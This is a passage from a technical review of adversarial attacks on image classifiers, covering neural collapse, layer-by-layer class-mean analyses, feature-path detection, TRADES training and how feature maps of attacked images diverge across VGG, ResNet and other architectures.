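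*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) shows that neurons trained to represent named concepts are also vulnerable, in networks that must base their decisions on a layer of such neurons. A standard that ruled out neurons for this vulnerability would also rule out neurons in a monkey's brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where cells prefer particular kinds of object. They used a model of each recording site to design perturbations, then showed the perturbed images to the animal. On average, a perturbation of Euclidean length just over 2.5 was enough to make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to its favourites (turning a single pixel from black to white has length 1.73). The sites were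 about ten times less sensitive than neurons in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than neurons in adversarially trained networks.

Guo and colleagues take this as a reason to drop the idea of "object detectors" in the brain too. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that a system can be robust even if none of its neurons is, because object categories may be encoded across a large population of cells. Their reply also applies to Dong and colleagues' measurements of single neurons, though less to $r_1$ and $r_2$, which cover the whole layer.

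The evidence supports only a narrower version of the claim. The labels have some value on natural images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) found that a method for linking neurons to concepts, first tried on one set of scene photographs, also worked on a second. Under a strong targeted attack, the labels of neurons in the late layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 mostly fail. It is unclear how much of this is due to the direction of the perturbation rather than its size, because neither study by Dong and colleagues includes random noise of the same size as a control.

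The opposite claim, that neurons detect true objects after adversarial training, needs at least as much caution. Such training can produce clearer maps of which pixels most affect the output. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to an implicit penalty on how sharply the output responds to the pixels. A network can become less sensitive in this way without coming to recognise objects as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. On the images generated to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance. The majority view of the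 other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

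## Distance to class means through the layers of VGG and ResNet

Dong and colleagues' distance ratios cover only one layer and don't show which class an attacked image ends up nearest to. Su and colleagues addressed both gaps by comparing attacked images with the clean class means, first in the penultimate layer (the last layer of features before the final linear classifier) and then after each earlier block of a VGG network and a ResNet-18. They trained these networks long enough for the clean class means to settle into a very regular pattern, called neural collapse, which makes any disturbance easy to see.

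### Neural collapse

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) calls it well documented. It has four parts, NC1 to NC4, and appears when training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly. In the formulas, $h_{i,c}$ is the penultimate activation vector of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_G$ are the class and global means as before, $C$ is the number of classes, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final classifier's weights and bias for class $c$.

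NC1 is the collapse of variation within each class. All images of a class end up with nearly the same activations, so $h_{i,c} \to \mu_c$. To measure it, Su and colleagues compare the spread within classes with the spread between them:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W\big), \quad \Sigma_W = \mathrm{avg}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{T}, \quad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{avg}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{T}.$$

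The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of division. With a single neuron, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means. An NC1 of zero indicates complete collapse.

NC2 concerns the arrangement of the class means. After centring, they all have the same length, and every pair is separated by the same angle, which is the largest angle that all pairs can share:

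$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with an angle of 120° between any two means as seen from the centre. The means of four classes form a tetrahedron, with an angle of 109.5°. The general shape is a simplex. The angle is 96.4° for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 90.6° for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

NC3 is the alignment of the classifier with the class means. Each weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu_G$. NC4 is that the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean:

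$$\arg\max_{c}\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_{c}\,\|h-\mu_c\|.$$

NC4 largely follows from the other parts. The squared distance from $h$ to a class mean is

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,(h-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_G) + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 the last term is too, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest product in the middle term. Under NC3, the classifier's scores rank the classes by that same product.

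Ordinary networks undergo neural collapse and are still easy to fool with adversarial attacks, although early work claimed that collapse helps against them. That claim is plausible because collapse arranges the classes in a simplex, which puts them all as far apart as possible. Su and colleagues therefore examined what an attack does to the simplex.

The collapse happens on training images, which limits nearly everything measured in the penultimate layer. Su and colleagues found no collapse on test images, even without an attack. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) treats collapse as mainly a product of optimisation, and found that networks with more collapse on their training data had learned features that transferred worse to other tasks.

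### What noise and attacks do to the last layer

Su and colleagues trained a VGG-11 (eight convolutional layers and a linear classifier) and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, with three runs of each. At regular points during training, they ran new PGD attacks on the training images against the current network, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. They also added Gaussian noise of similar size to the same images.

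The noise weakened the collapse only slightly, but the attack eliminated it. When the attacked images were grouped by their true class, neither the tight clusters nor the simplex remained. The loss of structure therefore comes from the direction of the perturbation. The damage grew steadily with the perturbation limit, from weaker attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 up to the full attack.

When Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked images by the network's wrong answer, the mean of the images labelled "truck", for example, pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of clean trucks. They describe the angle between the two means as generally small, and give 11.4° (0.2 radians) as a reference value, compared with 96.4° between two clean classes. They use the term "cluster leaping" for this movement of attacked images towards the wrong class's cluster.

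These small angles are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose an attack moves every image only halfway to the truck mean, just far enough to change the label, and that the images come equally from the nine other classes. The centred class means of a simplex add up to zero, so the average of the nine others is $-\tfrac19$ of the truck mean. The attacked images then average

$$\tfrac12\,\mu_{truck} + \tfrac12\cdot\big(-\tfrac19\big)\,\mu_{truck} = \tfrac49\,\mu_{truck}.$$

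This vector points exactly at the clean truck mean, although no single image moved more than halfway to it. In practice the mix of original classes is uneven, since untargeted attacks turn cats into dogs more readily than into ships, so the contributions of the original classes would not fully cancel. But a small angle between averages doesn't by itself show that the individual images jumped to the new class.

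### Attacking in a circle

The circular targeted attack, which aims each class at the next one on the list, removes this problem. It succeeded on every image, and each wrong label now contains images from only one original class, so differences between original classes can't cancel out in the mean. If these images had stopped halfway, their mean would lie 48.2° from both the target mean and the original one. The ten attacked means would also be unequally spaced, because those next to each other on the list would share a class and be only 68° apart.

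Su and colleagues instead found that the attacked class means had nearly equal angles between them, and that each was closely aligned with the clean mean of its target class. The attack had therefore moved the average image well past the boundary. The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, agree.

The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that attacked points "end up almost exactly in the target class-mean vertex". Its measurements don't fully support this. On CIFAR-10, the attacked means had unequal lengths, unlike the clean means, and NC1 did not fall towards zero, so individual images stayed scattered around their new mean. On average, the attacked images have the target class's direction, but not its exact position or tight clustering. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that attacked images are often improbable members of the class the network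 assigns them.

Su and colleagues find it surprising that even an untargeted attack ends up aligned with one particular wrong class. The loss function offers a partial explanation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, the loss for true class $y$ rises fastest if the penultimate activations move in the direction

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(w_c - w_y).$$

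Once one wrong class $k$ has most of the probability, the loss gradient with respect to the final-layer features is roughly $w_k - w_y$, which under NC3 points from the mean of the true class to the mean of class $k$. Each step towards $k$ raises $p_k$, so the next step points more directly at $k$. The real path will be less direct because an attacker changes pixels and can't move the activations freely. PGD also uses all its steps, while an attack that stops as soon as the label changes would probably leave images much closer to the midpoint between the two means.

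### The nearest class mean at each layer

Class means can be computed at any layer, so the nearest-mean rule can serve as a simple classifier throughout the network. Su and colleagues computed the means from clean training images after each of VGG's eight convolutional blocks, and after the first layer and each of the four main stages of ResNet-18. They then assigned every attacked image to the class with the nearest mean.

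On clean images, the classes separate gradually. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found that the angle between class means grows steadily with depth, while most of the reduction in spread within classes happens in the shallower layers. Su and colleagues saw a similar progression in NC1. In the early layers, NC1 was the same for attacked and clean images, and it differed only in later layers.

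In the early layers, the nearest-mean classifier labelled about 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, for both training and test images. Guessing would get 10% right, and the complete network got essentially none right. So the early activations still contain some information about the original class, and later layers change the classification to a different one.

An early layer has not yet separated the classes well, so its nearest-mean classifier is weak even on clean images. A fair comparison of early and late layers therefore measures how far each layer's accuracy falls from its clean level, rather than treating the early layers' 40% accuracy under attack as their robustness. Su and colleagues also observe that this early accuracy is higher than in the same layers of an adversarially trained network, but they rightly add that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because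 each network faced attacks made against itself.

Results are similar in a much deeper network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer of a ResNet-152. They then attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images, again at 8/255, to change the network's final prediction. The probes lost little accuracy except in the last few layers, which were also the only layers where the probability of the target class rose. *FACM* (2022) likewise reports that intermediate layers keep useful features of the original class, and uses these features to correct the network's prediction.

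Su and colleagues also write that clean and adversarial images are indistinguishable in the early layers. Equal NC1 doesn't establish this, because NC1 compares spreads and would stay the same if an attack shifted all of a layer's activations by the same amount. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacked images produce statistically different outputs in early layers of VGG and ResNet networks. Retraining only the later layers on attacked images was not enough to make these networks robust, and they conclude that the susceptibility lies in the low-level layers.

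These findings conflict less than they seem to. The early layers let through a shift that is too small, or in the wrong direction, to bring an image near another class's mean, and later layers turn that shift into a change of class. Nearest means and probes show where the class changes, whereas retraining shows which layers could have stopped the shift, and these may be different layers.

### Following an image's path

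Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, turned this layer-by-layer change into a way to detect attacked images. They used cosine similarity instead of distance, and measured it after each residual block (the unit of a ResNet that a shortcut connection spans). For class $c$ at block $l$, they average the activations of the training images and scale the result to length 1:

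$$\mu_c^l = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} h_{c,i}^l\Big).$$

The similarity $s_c^l$ is the cosine between a test image's activations at that block and $\mu_c^l$. The series of these similarities through the network is what Sun and colleagues call comparing feature paths. A weighted sum over blocks gives one score per class, and the highest of these scores decides whether the image counts as clean:

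$$S_c = \sum_{l} \omega_l\, s_c^l, \qquad S_{\max} = \max_c S_c, \qquad \text{adversarial if } S_{\max} < \tau .$$

An invented example shows why this can work. A clean cat image might have similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with the cat means at three blocks, which average 0.8. An attacked cat image might have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 with the cat means, which average 0.5, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 with the truck means, which average 0.57. The attacked image matches cats at the first block and trucks at the last, so on average it matches neither class well.

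For the same reason, Sun and colleagues leave out the final blocks where the features have collapsed. In those blocks, cluster leaping makes an attacked image look like a normal member of the wrong class, so including them would raise the image's score.

Sun and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 clean test images and 10,000 attacked ones. One was a ResNet-20 whose later blocks show progressive collapse, and the other was a standard ResNet-18 without marked clustering. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255. The detector caught 80.28% of the attacked images for the ResNet-20 and had a reported detection accuracy of 82.8% for the ResNet-18. The best threshold $\tau$ was 0.6855 for both. Tight clusters therefore seem to matter little for detection.

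The second step is to recover the right label. If the detector accepts an image, the network's prediction is kept. Otherwise, blocks 2, 3 and 4 each vote for the class with the most similar mean, and the majority vote determines the label. Blocks 3 and 4 alone give 43% adversarial accuracy for the ResNet-20 and 45.12% for the ResNet-18, and adding block 2 raises each by about one percentage point.

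| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Standard training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-20 | Feature paths | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-18 | Standard training | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |
| ResNet-18 | Feature paths | 80.01% | 46.1% |

The feature paths lower the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by about 12 points compared with the standard network. Most of this loss probably comes from false alarms, because when the detector rejects a clean image, a less accurate vote among the middle blocks classifies it instead. Sun and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate, which anyone who wants to use the detector would need.

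### Is the robustness inherent?

Sun and colleagues conclude from these results that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that researchers had overlooked, and that it comes close to what adversarial training achieves without the extra computation. The table doesn't support that conclusion, because its rows describe different tests.

AutoPGD computed the attacks against the network's final output. The adversarially trained network is scored on that output, so its 50.74% is accuracy under an attack aimed directly at what is being tested. The feature-path method's prediction depends partly on the middle blocks, which the attack did not target. Its 46.1% measures how much of the original class survives in the middle of a network when an attacker targets only the final output. This is an interesting property of the activations, but it differs from robustness, which is accuracy against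 an attacker who takes the whole system into account.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found direct evidence that middle layers have no special protection. When they aimed attacks at the probe on a particular layer, that probe's accuracy dropped to zero, whether the layer was early, middle or late. Each attack mostly affected nearby layers and had little effect on distant ones, so which layers look steady depends on where the attacker aims. The two researchers built a defence on this separation between layers, and it scored well on standard tests. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tested it with attacks suited to the complete system, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%. The feature-path method would not necessarily suffer the same drop, but its robustness is unknown until someone runs the equivalent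 test.

Sun and colleagues used attacked images to tune their method, although they also write that it uses no prior information about attacks. They set the threshold to best separate clean from attacked images, and chose the voting blocks by their accuracy on attacked images. They don't describe a separate set of images for making these choices, so the reported figures may somewhat overstate the method's performance, even for AutoPGD.

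### Adversarial training and TRADES

The networks so far were trained on clean images, but Su and colleagues also trained the same architectures adversarially until they classified every training image correctly, attacked or not. Neural collapse occurred here too, with the clean images forming one simplex and the attacked images another. The angle between matching class means shrank to nearly zero, so the two simplices coincide. The attacked images were still more scattered around their class means than clean or noisy ones.

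The angle between the two sets of means first grew and then shrank during training. Su and colleagues explain that the network has barely separated the classes at first, so an attack has no distinct class to move an image toward. As clean clusters form, the attacks start to succeed and pull the means apart. Adversarial training then gradually brings them back together. The collapse through the layers was also more gradual than in the standard networks.

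The results on test images don't support the idea that matching simplices make a network robust. Robust accuracy on test images was below 40%, and attacked test images did not form a simplex. Much of the simplex geometry therefore reflects how closely the network has fitted its training set, including the attacked images. Su and colleagues also observed that robust test accuracy rose slightly at the end of adversarial training while the class means of the test images moved further from a simplex.

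A different training method makes the point more sharply. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which trains on clean images for accuracy and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output:

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \cdot \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} KL\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

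The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is the TRADES penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how much the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images differ. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Standard adversarial training trains the network to predict the right label for the attacked image, whereas the TRADES penalty doesn't use the label and only encourages matching probabilities. This is meant to push the decision boundary away from the images. The attack used during training has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero.

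The constant $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gave 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A $\beta$ of 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%, and a $\beta$ of 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%. In a larger network, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.92% and 56.61%, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers still compare against TRADES, for instance in *SORA* (2026), which also uses $\beta = 6$.

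Su and colleagues also trained their networks with TRADES, also at $\beta = 6$, until both terms of the loss were close to zero, but neural collapse did not occur. On both clean and attacked images, the collapse measures were about ten times as large as after adversarial training, which means far less collapse. The class means did not approach a simplex. Su and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The fact that TRADES acts on outputs and not on features doesn't alone explain this, because ordinary adversarial training also acts only on outputs.

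So robustness does not require neural collapse, and the standard networks had already shown that collapse does not guarantee robustness. *CÆNL* (2026) reasonably concludes that robustness has to be tested separately, because it does not follow from compact features on clean images. But TRADES is not an example of robustness without *consistency*, because its penalty is designed to keep the output the same under attack. It lacks tight, evenly spaced clusters, but the tightness of a cluster does not determine how far it moves under attack.

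### When accuracy and stability rank defences differently

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report that networks with higher accuracy under attack had less steady activations. We would expect the opposite if defences worked by keeping activations steady. Their networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and no convolutions. They trained these networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and used only single-step attacks, so the result may not carry over to VGG or ResNet.

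They trained three networks normally and 45 adversarially, with three runs for each combination of three attacks and five strengths. All three attacks use the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels but scale it differently. FGSM changes every pixel by $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ attack scales the whole change to a Euclidean length of $\epsilon$. Their "$\ell_\infty$ attack" divides $g$ by its largest entry, so the most sensitive pixel changes by $\epsilon$ and the others by less.

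To measure stability, they divided the average distance between each clean image and its attacked version by the median distance between clean images. Steinberg and Munro used a similar ratio, but divided by an average instead of a median. They computed the ratio for the penultimate layer after reducing it to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a method for visualising how activations are arranged. They also checked how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours included its own clean version.

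The $\ell_\infty$ network lost the least accuracy under the attack it had trained on. At the second-highest strength, its accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM network and 22.0 for the $\ell_2$ network. But it had the largest average displacement across all three attacks, at 0.153, and the clean version was still among the ten nearest neighbours in only 55% of cases.

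The two rankings use different attacks, though, and this accounts for the reversal. At that strength the average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.32, while the average FGSM perturbation had a length of 1.33. The $\ell_\infty$ network had the easiest exam. Accuracy under shared attacks at the same strength puts it last:

| Training | FGSM attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
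|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

The $\ell_\infty$ network also has the lowest accuracy of the three defended networks under every attack at the strengths just below and just above this one. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and geometry agree when all networks face common attacks. Their headline result therefore mostly shows the problem with scoring each defence on its own attack, and is not good evidence that stable activations and accurate answers conflict.

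A smaller disagreement remains, because activations can become considerably steadier without much gain in accuracy. Under the strongest FGSM attack, the ordinary network lost 85.6 points of accuracy, the $\ell_\infty$ network 72.1 and the FGSM network 32.6. Compared with the ordinary network, the $\ell_\infty$ network therefore had about a quarter of the FGSM network's gain in accuracy. But it had more than half of the FGSM network's gain in stability, since displacement was 0.414 in the ordinary network, 0.300 in the $\ell_\infty$ network and 0.206 in the FGSM network.

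### How much consistency a robust network needs

The geometry of the last layer explains why displacement and accuracy needn't match. Under the nearest-mean rule, an image of class $y$ keeps its correct label as long as its activations $h$ satisfy, for every other class $k$,

$$(h-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_k-\mu_y) < \tfrac12\,\|\mu_k-\mu_y\|^2 .$$

An attacked image may therefore move almost halfway to another class's mean without changing its label. The condition also restricts movement only along the differences between class means. With ten classes these span nine dimensions, while the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512. The activations can move any distance in the remaining 503 without changing the label, so whether the label changes depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length.

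Robustness requires some consistency almost by definition, because the last layer has to keep attacked images on the right side of the decision boundaries. It doesn't require the stronger kinds. A robust network doesn't need tight clusters, as TRADES shows, and nothing requires each image to stay close to its original activations. Consistency in the early layers also isn't enough for robustness, since standard networks have a fair amount of it and still misclassify attacked images.

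It is less clear whether robust networks in practice keep their class means in place beyond what the boundaries require. Adversarially trained networks do so on their training images. For TRADES, Su and colleagues report how tightly the images cluster but not the angle between clean and attacked class means, which would show whether the means stay in place.

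## How far and in which directions feature maps move in different architectures

Distances to class means show which class an attacked image moves towards, but not how much of the image's original activation pattern remains. Three studies measured this directly by comparing each image's feature maps at several depths before and after an attack (Yoon and colleagues, 2019; Steinberg and Munro, 2022; Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024). Together they cover eleven trained networks.

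| Study | Networks | Clean images | Network the attacks used | Distances divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | ResNet V2-50, VGG-19, SENet-154, Inception-ResNet V2, DenseNet-201 | 1,000 from TinyImageNet | A separate ResNet-18 | Number of elements (Euclidean only) |
| Steinberg and Munro | ResNet-18 | 9,267 from CIFAR-10 | The measured network | Average distance between clean images |
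| Mikriukov and colleagues | VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 400 from ImageNet | The measured network, except for patches | Nothing (cosine similarity) |

In all three studies, the feature maps of attacked images generally differ more from those of the originals late in the network than early on. The results differ for the last few steps before the output, probably mostly because of the differences listed in the last column of the table.

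### Five architectures and a jump at the output

Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned five ImageNet-trained classifiers on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, until each labelled more than 99% of the training images correctly. VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet V2-50, SENet-154 and Inception-ResNet V2 have shortcut connections. SENet-154 also reweights its channels for every image, and Inception-ResNet V2 also applies filters of several sizes in parallel. In DenseNet-201, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

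Clean and attacked feature maps were compared by cosine distance and by Euclidean distance divided by the number of elements $n$. Both distances were averaged over 1,000 training images at seven to fourteen points in each network.

The Euclidean distance stayed small through the convolutional layers, then rose sharply in the final fully connected layer, with the largest increase in VGG-19. The cosine distance rose steadily through the convolutional layers of ResNet V2-50, VGG-19 and SENet-154, but rose, fell and rose again in Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201. At the final layer it dropped almost to zero in every network except ResNet V2-50, where it rose sharply and the Euclidean distance stayed comparatively low.

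Part of the Euclidean jump comes from dividing by $n$, which inflates distances in small layers, by about 4.5-fold between VGG-19's last hidden layer (4,096 elements) and its output (200). The final layer is also the only one that Yoon and colleagues measured without a ReLU after it. To test whether this mattered, they added a softer ReLU that keeps a quarter of every negative value to the end of DenseNet-201. The Euclidean distance fell and the cosine distance rose, much as in ResNet V2-50, but the network's accuracy under attack hardly changed. Replacing the fully connected layer with a convolutional one barely changed either distance. Zhang and colleagues also found that the exact measuring point matters, because by their measure ReLU layers amplify a perturbation and convolutional layers dampen it.

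The cosine distance between clean and adversarial scores can be close to zero even at the layer where the answer changes. Suppose the scores for three classes are (12, 10, 9) on a clean image and (10, 12, 9) after an attack. The answer changes, but the cosine distance is only 0.012 because all the scores are large and positive. Subtracting 10 from every score changes neither the answer nor the class probabilities, yet it raises the cosine distance to 0.8. A small cosine distance between scores is therefore weak evidence that the attack had little effect.

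Yoon and colleagues suggest from this pattern that attacks mostly change the length of the score vector in four of the networks and its direction in ResNet V2-50, and that the networks' decision boundaries therefore have different shapes. This can't be right for the scores themselves, because each network picks the class with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class that is. An attack has to change the vector's direction at least slightly to succeed.

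The attacks also make it harder to rank the five networks. Yoon and colleagues computed the gradients on a ResNet-18 and then tested the resulting images on the other networks, which is a weaker test than attacking each network directly. The five networks still correctly labelled 91.2% to 98.9% of the images in the mildest FGSM set. Under a mild iterated version of FGSM, VGG-19 kept 52.2% accuracy and ResNet V2-50 kept 77.7%, so the average distance for ResNet V2-50 includes far more images that the network still labelled correctly. The stronger FGSM set allows a fairer comparison, since accuracy on it ranged only from 27.7% to 35.1%.

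The study originally aimed to explain why cleaning attacked images helps so little. Yoon and colleagues trained a denoising network to restore the original pixels. On the stronger iterated attack, denoising cut the mean squared pixel difference from 4.22 to 1.63, but VGG-19's accuracy rose only from 32.2% to 48.2%. A plausible reason, based on the measured distances, is that VGG-19 amplified the remaining perturbation to a similar level by the last layer. ResNet V2-50 benefited more, with accuracy rising from 41.1% to 69.2%.

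### Ten measuring points in one ResNet-18

Steinberg and Munro removed most of the scale problem by dividing by the average distance between clean images. They trained a ResNet-18 to 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images and ran untargeted attacks on the 9,267 it classified correctly. They measured at ten points. The first is the image itself, the next five come after the first convolution and each of the network's four stages, and the seventh comes after pooling, which leaves 512 numbers. The last three are the class scores, the probabilities computed from them, and a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere, each with ten numbers.

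FGSM and BIM could change each pixel by at most 3/255, and BIM took ten steps of 1/255. C&W measured its changes by Euclidean length and took up to 1,000 steps. FGSM fooled the network on 83.20% of the images, BIM on 99.71% and C&W on all of them. The C&W changes were so slight that rounding the pixels to the usual 256 levels would have essentially undone the attack, so Steinberg and Munro left those images unrounded.

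For all three attacks, the average Euclidean and cosine distances mostly grew with depth. BIM gave the smoothest rise. FGSM produced a visible jump between the class scores and the probabilities. C&W moved the intermediate activations least, and its jump came at the last step, from the probabilities to the chosen class.

C&W can stop with the wrong class barely ahead, so the probabilities might go from (1, 0) to (0.49, 0.51), a distance of 0.72. If only the predicted class is kept, the move becomes (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, and the narrow margin between the classes is lost.

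The value at the last measuring point is the same for every attack, because Steinberg and Munro kept only the successful ones and any two different answers are equally far apart. With ten classes of equal size, nine in ten pairs of clean images have different answers, so each attack scores 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This value gives a sense of scale for the earlier layers.

The average distance fell only between the pooled features and the class scores, the same step where Yoon and colleagues had found a very large increase. The difference in divisors probably explains most of this contradiction. Training pushes the scores of different classes far apart, so the last layer spreads out attacked and clean images alike. Dividing by the distance between clean images removes that spread from the result, but dividing by the number of elements does not. The networks, datasets and attacks also differ,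 so a direct test would need to apply both divisors to the same activations.

### An accelerating fall in cosine similarity

Mikriukov and colleagues attacked more networks directly, and used targeted attacks throughout. They chose eight ImageNet classes (taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana) with 50 images each. In all five networks they attacked every image towards each of the other seven classes with BIM, PGD and C&W:

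$$8 \times 7 \times 50 \times 3 \times 5 = 42{,}000 \text{ attacked images}.$$

They also pasted an adversarial patch on each of the 400 clean images. A patch visibly changes only one region of the image, like a sticker. These patches came from a public dataset and push networks towards the label "banana".

The cosine similarity between clean and attacked feature maps fell slowly in early layers and faster and faster in later ones. Under BIM and PGD, it was close to 0.2 in the last measured layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Similarity fell less under C&W. In the plotted patch example, from garbage truck to banana, the early layers changed about as much as under BIM and PGD, but similarity then fell less steeply and ended near the C&W level.

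Mikriukov and colleagues call this a snowball effect and describe the decline as exponential. Four layers per network are enough to show that the fall gets steeper, but hardly enough to establish its mathematical form. The fall can also get steeper without each layer amplifying the perturbation more than the one before. For example, if a perturbation at right angles to the original activations doubles in relative size at each measured layer, from 0.25 to 0.5, 1 and 2 times their length, the cosine similarity falls from 0.97 to 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45. The first drop is 0.08 and the second is 0.19, although the growth rate is constant.

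A similarity of 0.2 is low, but the study lacks a baseline for judging it. Neurons in late layers often respond to few images, so two clean photographs of different classes may also have a fairly low cosine similarity there. In that case, an attacked image of a fire truck would differ from the original about as much as a photograph of a taxi does, which is a big change but not an extraordinary one. Applying Steinberg and Munro's divisor would show whether this is the case.

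Changes in later layers also appear outside convolutional networks. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the first three layers of a vision transformer had few neurons that mattered only for attacked images, and that the middle layers had many more.

### Why attacks grow where noise shrinks

Unlike the three studies, *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) compares attacks with random noise of the same size. It tracks the noise and the perturbations from FGSM images that fooled the network through every residual unit of two very deep networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, both trained on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of perturbation mostly grew in the first two of the three stages, and the attack grew faster than the noise. In the last stage, the noise shrank, while the attack jumped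 in size near the end.

They explain the difference by approximating each unit with a linear map, which works for small perturbations. Any linear map has a set of perpendicular input directions, each of which it stretches or shrinks by its own factor $\sigma_k$, called a singular value. If a perturbation has a component of size $\alpha_k$ along direction $k$, its length after the map is

$$\|\delta z\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \alpha_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}.$$

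A unit can shrink random noise and still amplify an adversarial perturbation. For example, a hypothetical unit with 100 directions might stretch one of them fivefold and halve the other 99. A random perturbation of length 1 spreads evenly over all the directions, so its length falls to 0.71. An adversarial perturbation of length 1 with half of its squared length along the stretched direction grows to a length of 3.55.

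In ResNet-110, units near the end of the last stage had fewer directions with a stretch factor above 1 than earlier units did. But the attack lined up much more closely with the most stretched direction in the final unit than in earlier units, while the noise did not. Direction clearly matters a great deal for how far feature maps move, though the size of the effect may vary, since Rothauge and colleagues plot only ten images and use a single-step attack.

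### Changes in concepts

Mikriukov and colleagues then studied these directions in one late layer of each network, starting with what they call concepts. At each position of a layer's feature maps, the activations of all $c$ channels form one vector. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates every such vector as a weighted sum of the same few directions, which have no negative entries. Each direction is a concept, and a map of its weights shows where in an image it is active. Some concepts correspond to something recognisable, such as windshields, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

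They extracted concepts separately from clean and attacked images and paired them by how well their maps overlapped. In ResNet-18, for fire trucks attacked towards "taxi", the windshield concept highlighted a different area after the attack. BIM also introduced a concept that they could not interpret. The concept for the bottom of the cabin dropped from first to third in importance under both BIM and C&W. Across all networks and class pairs, BIM and PGD produced similar numbers of weak or missing matches, and C&W produced the fewest.

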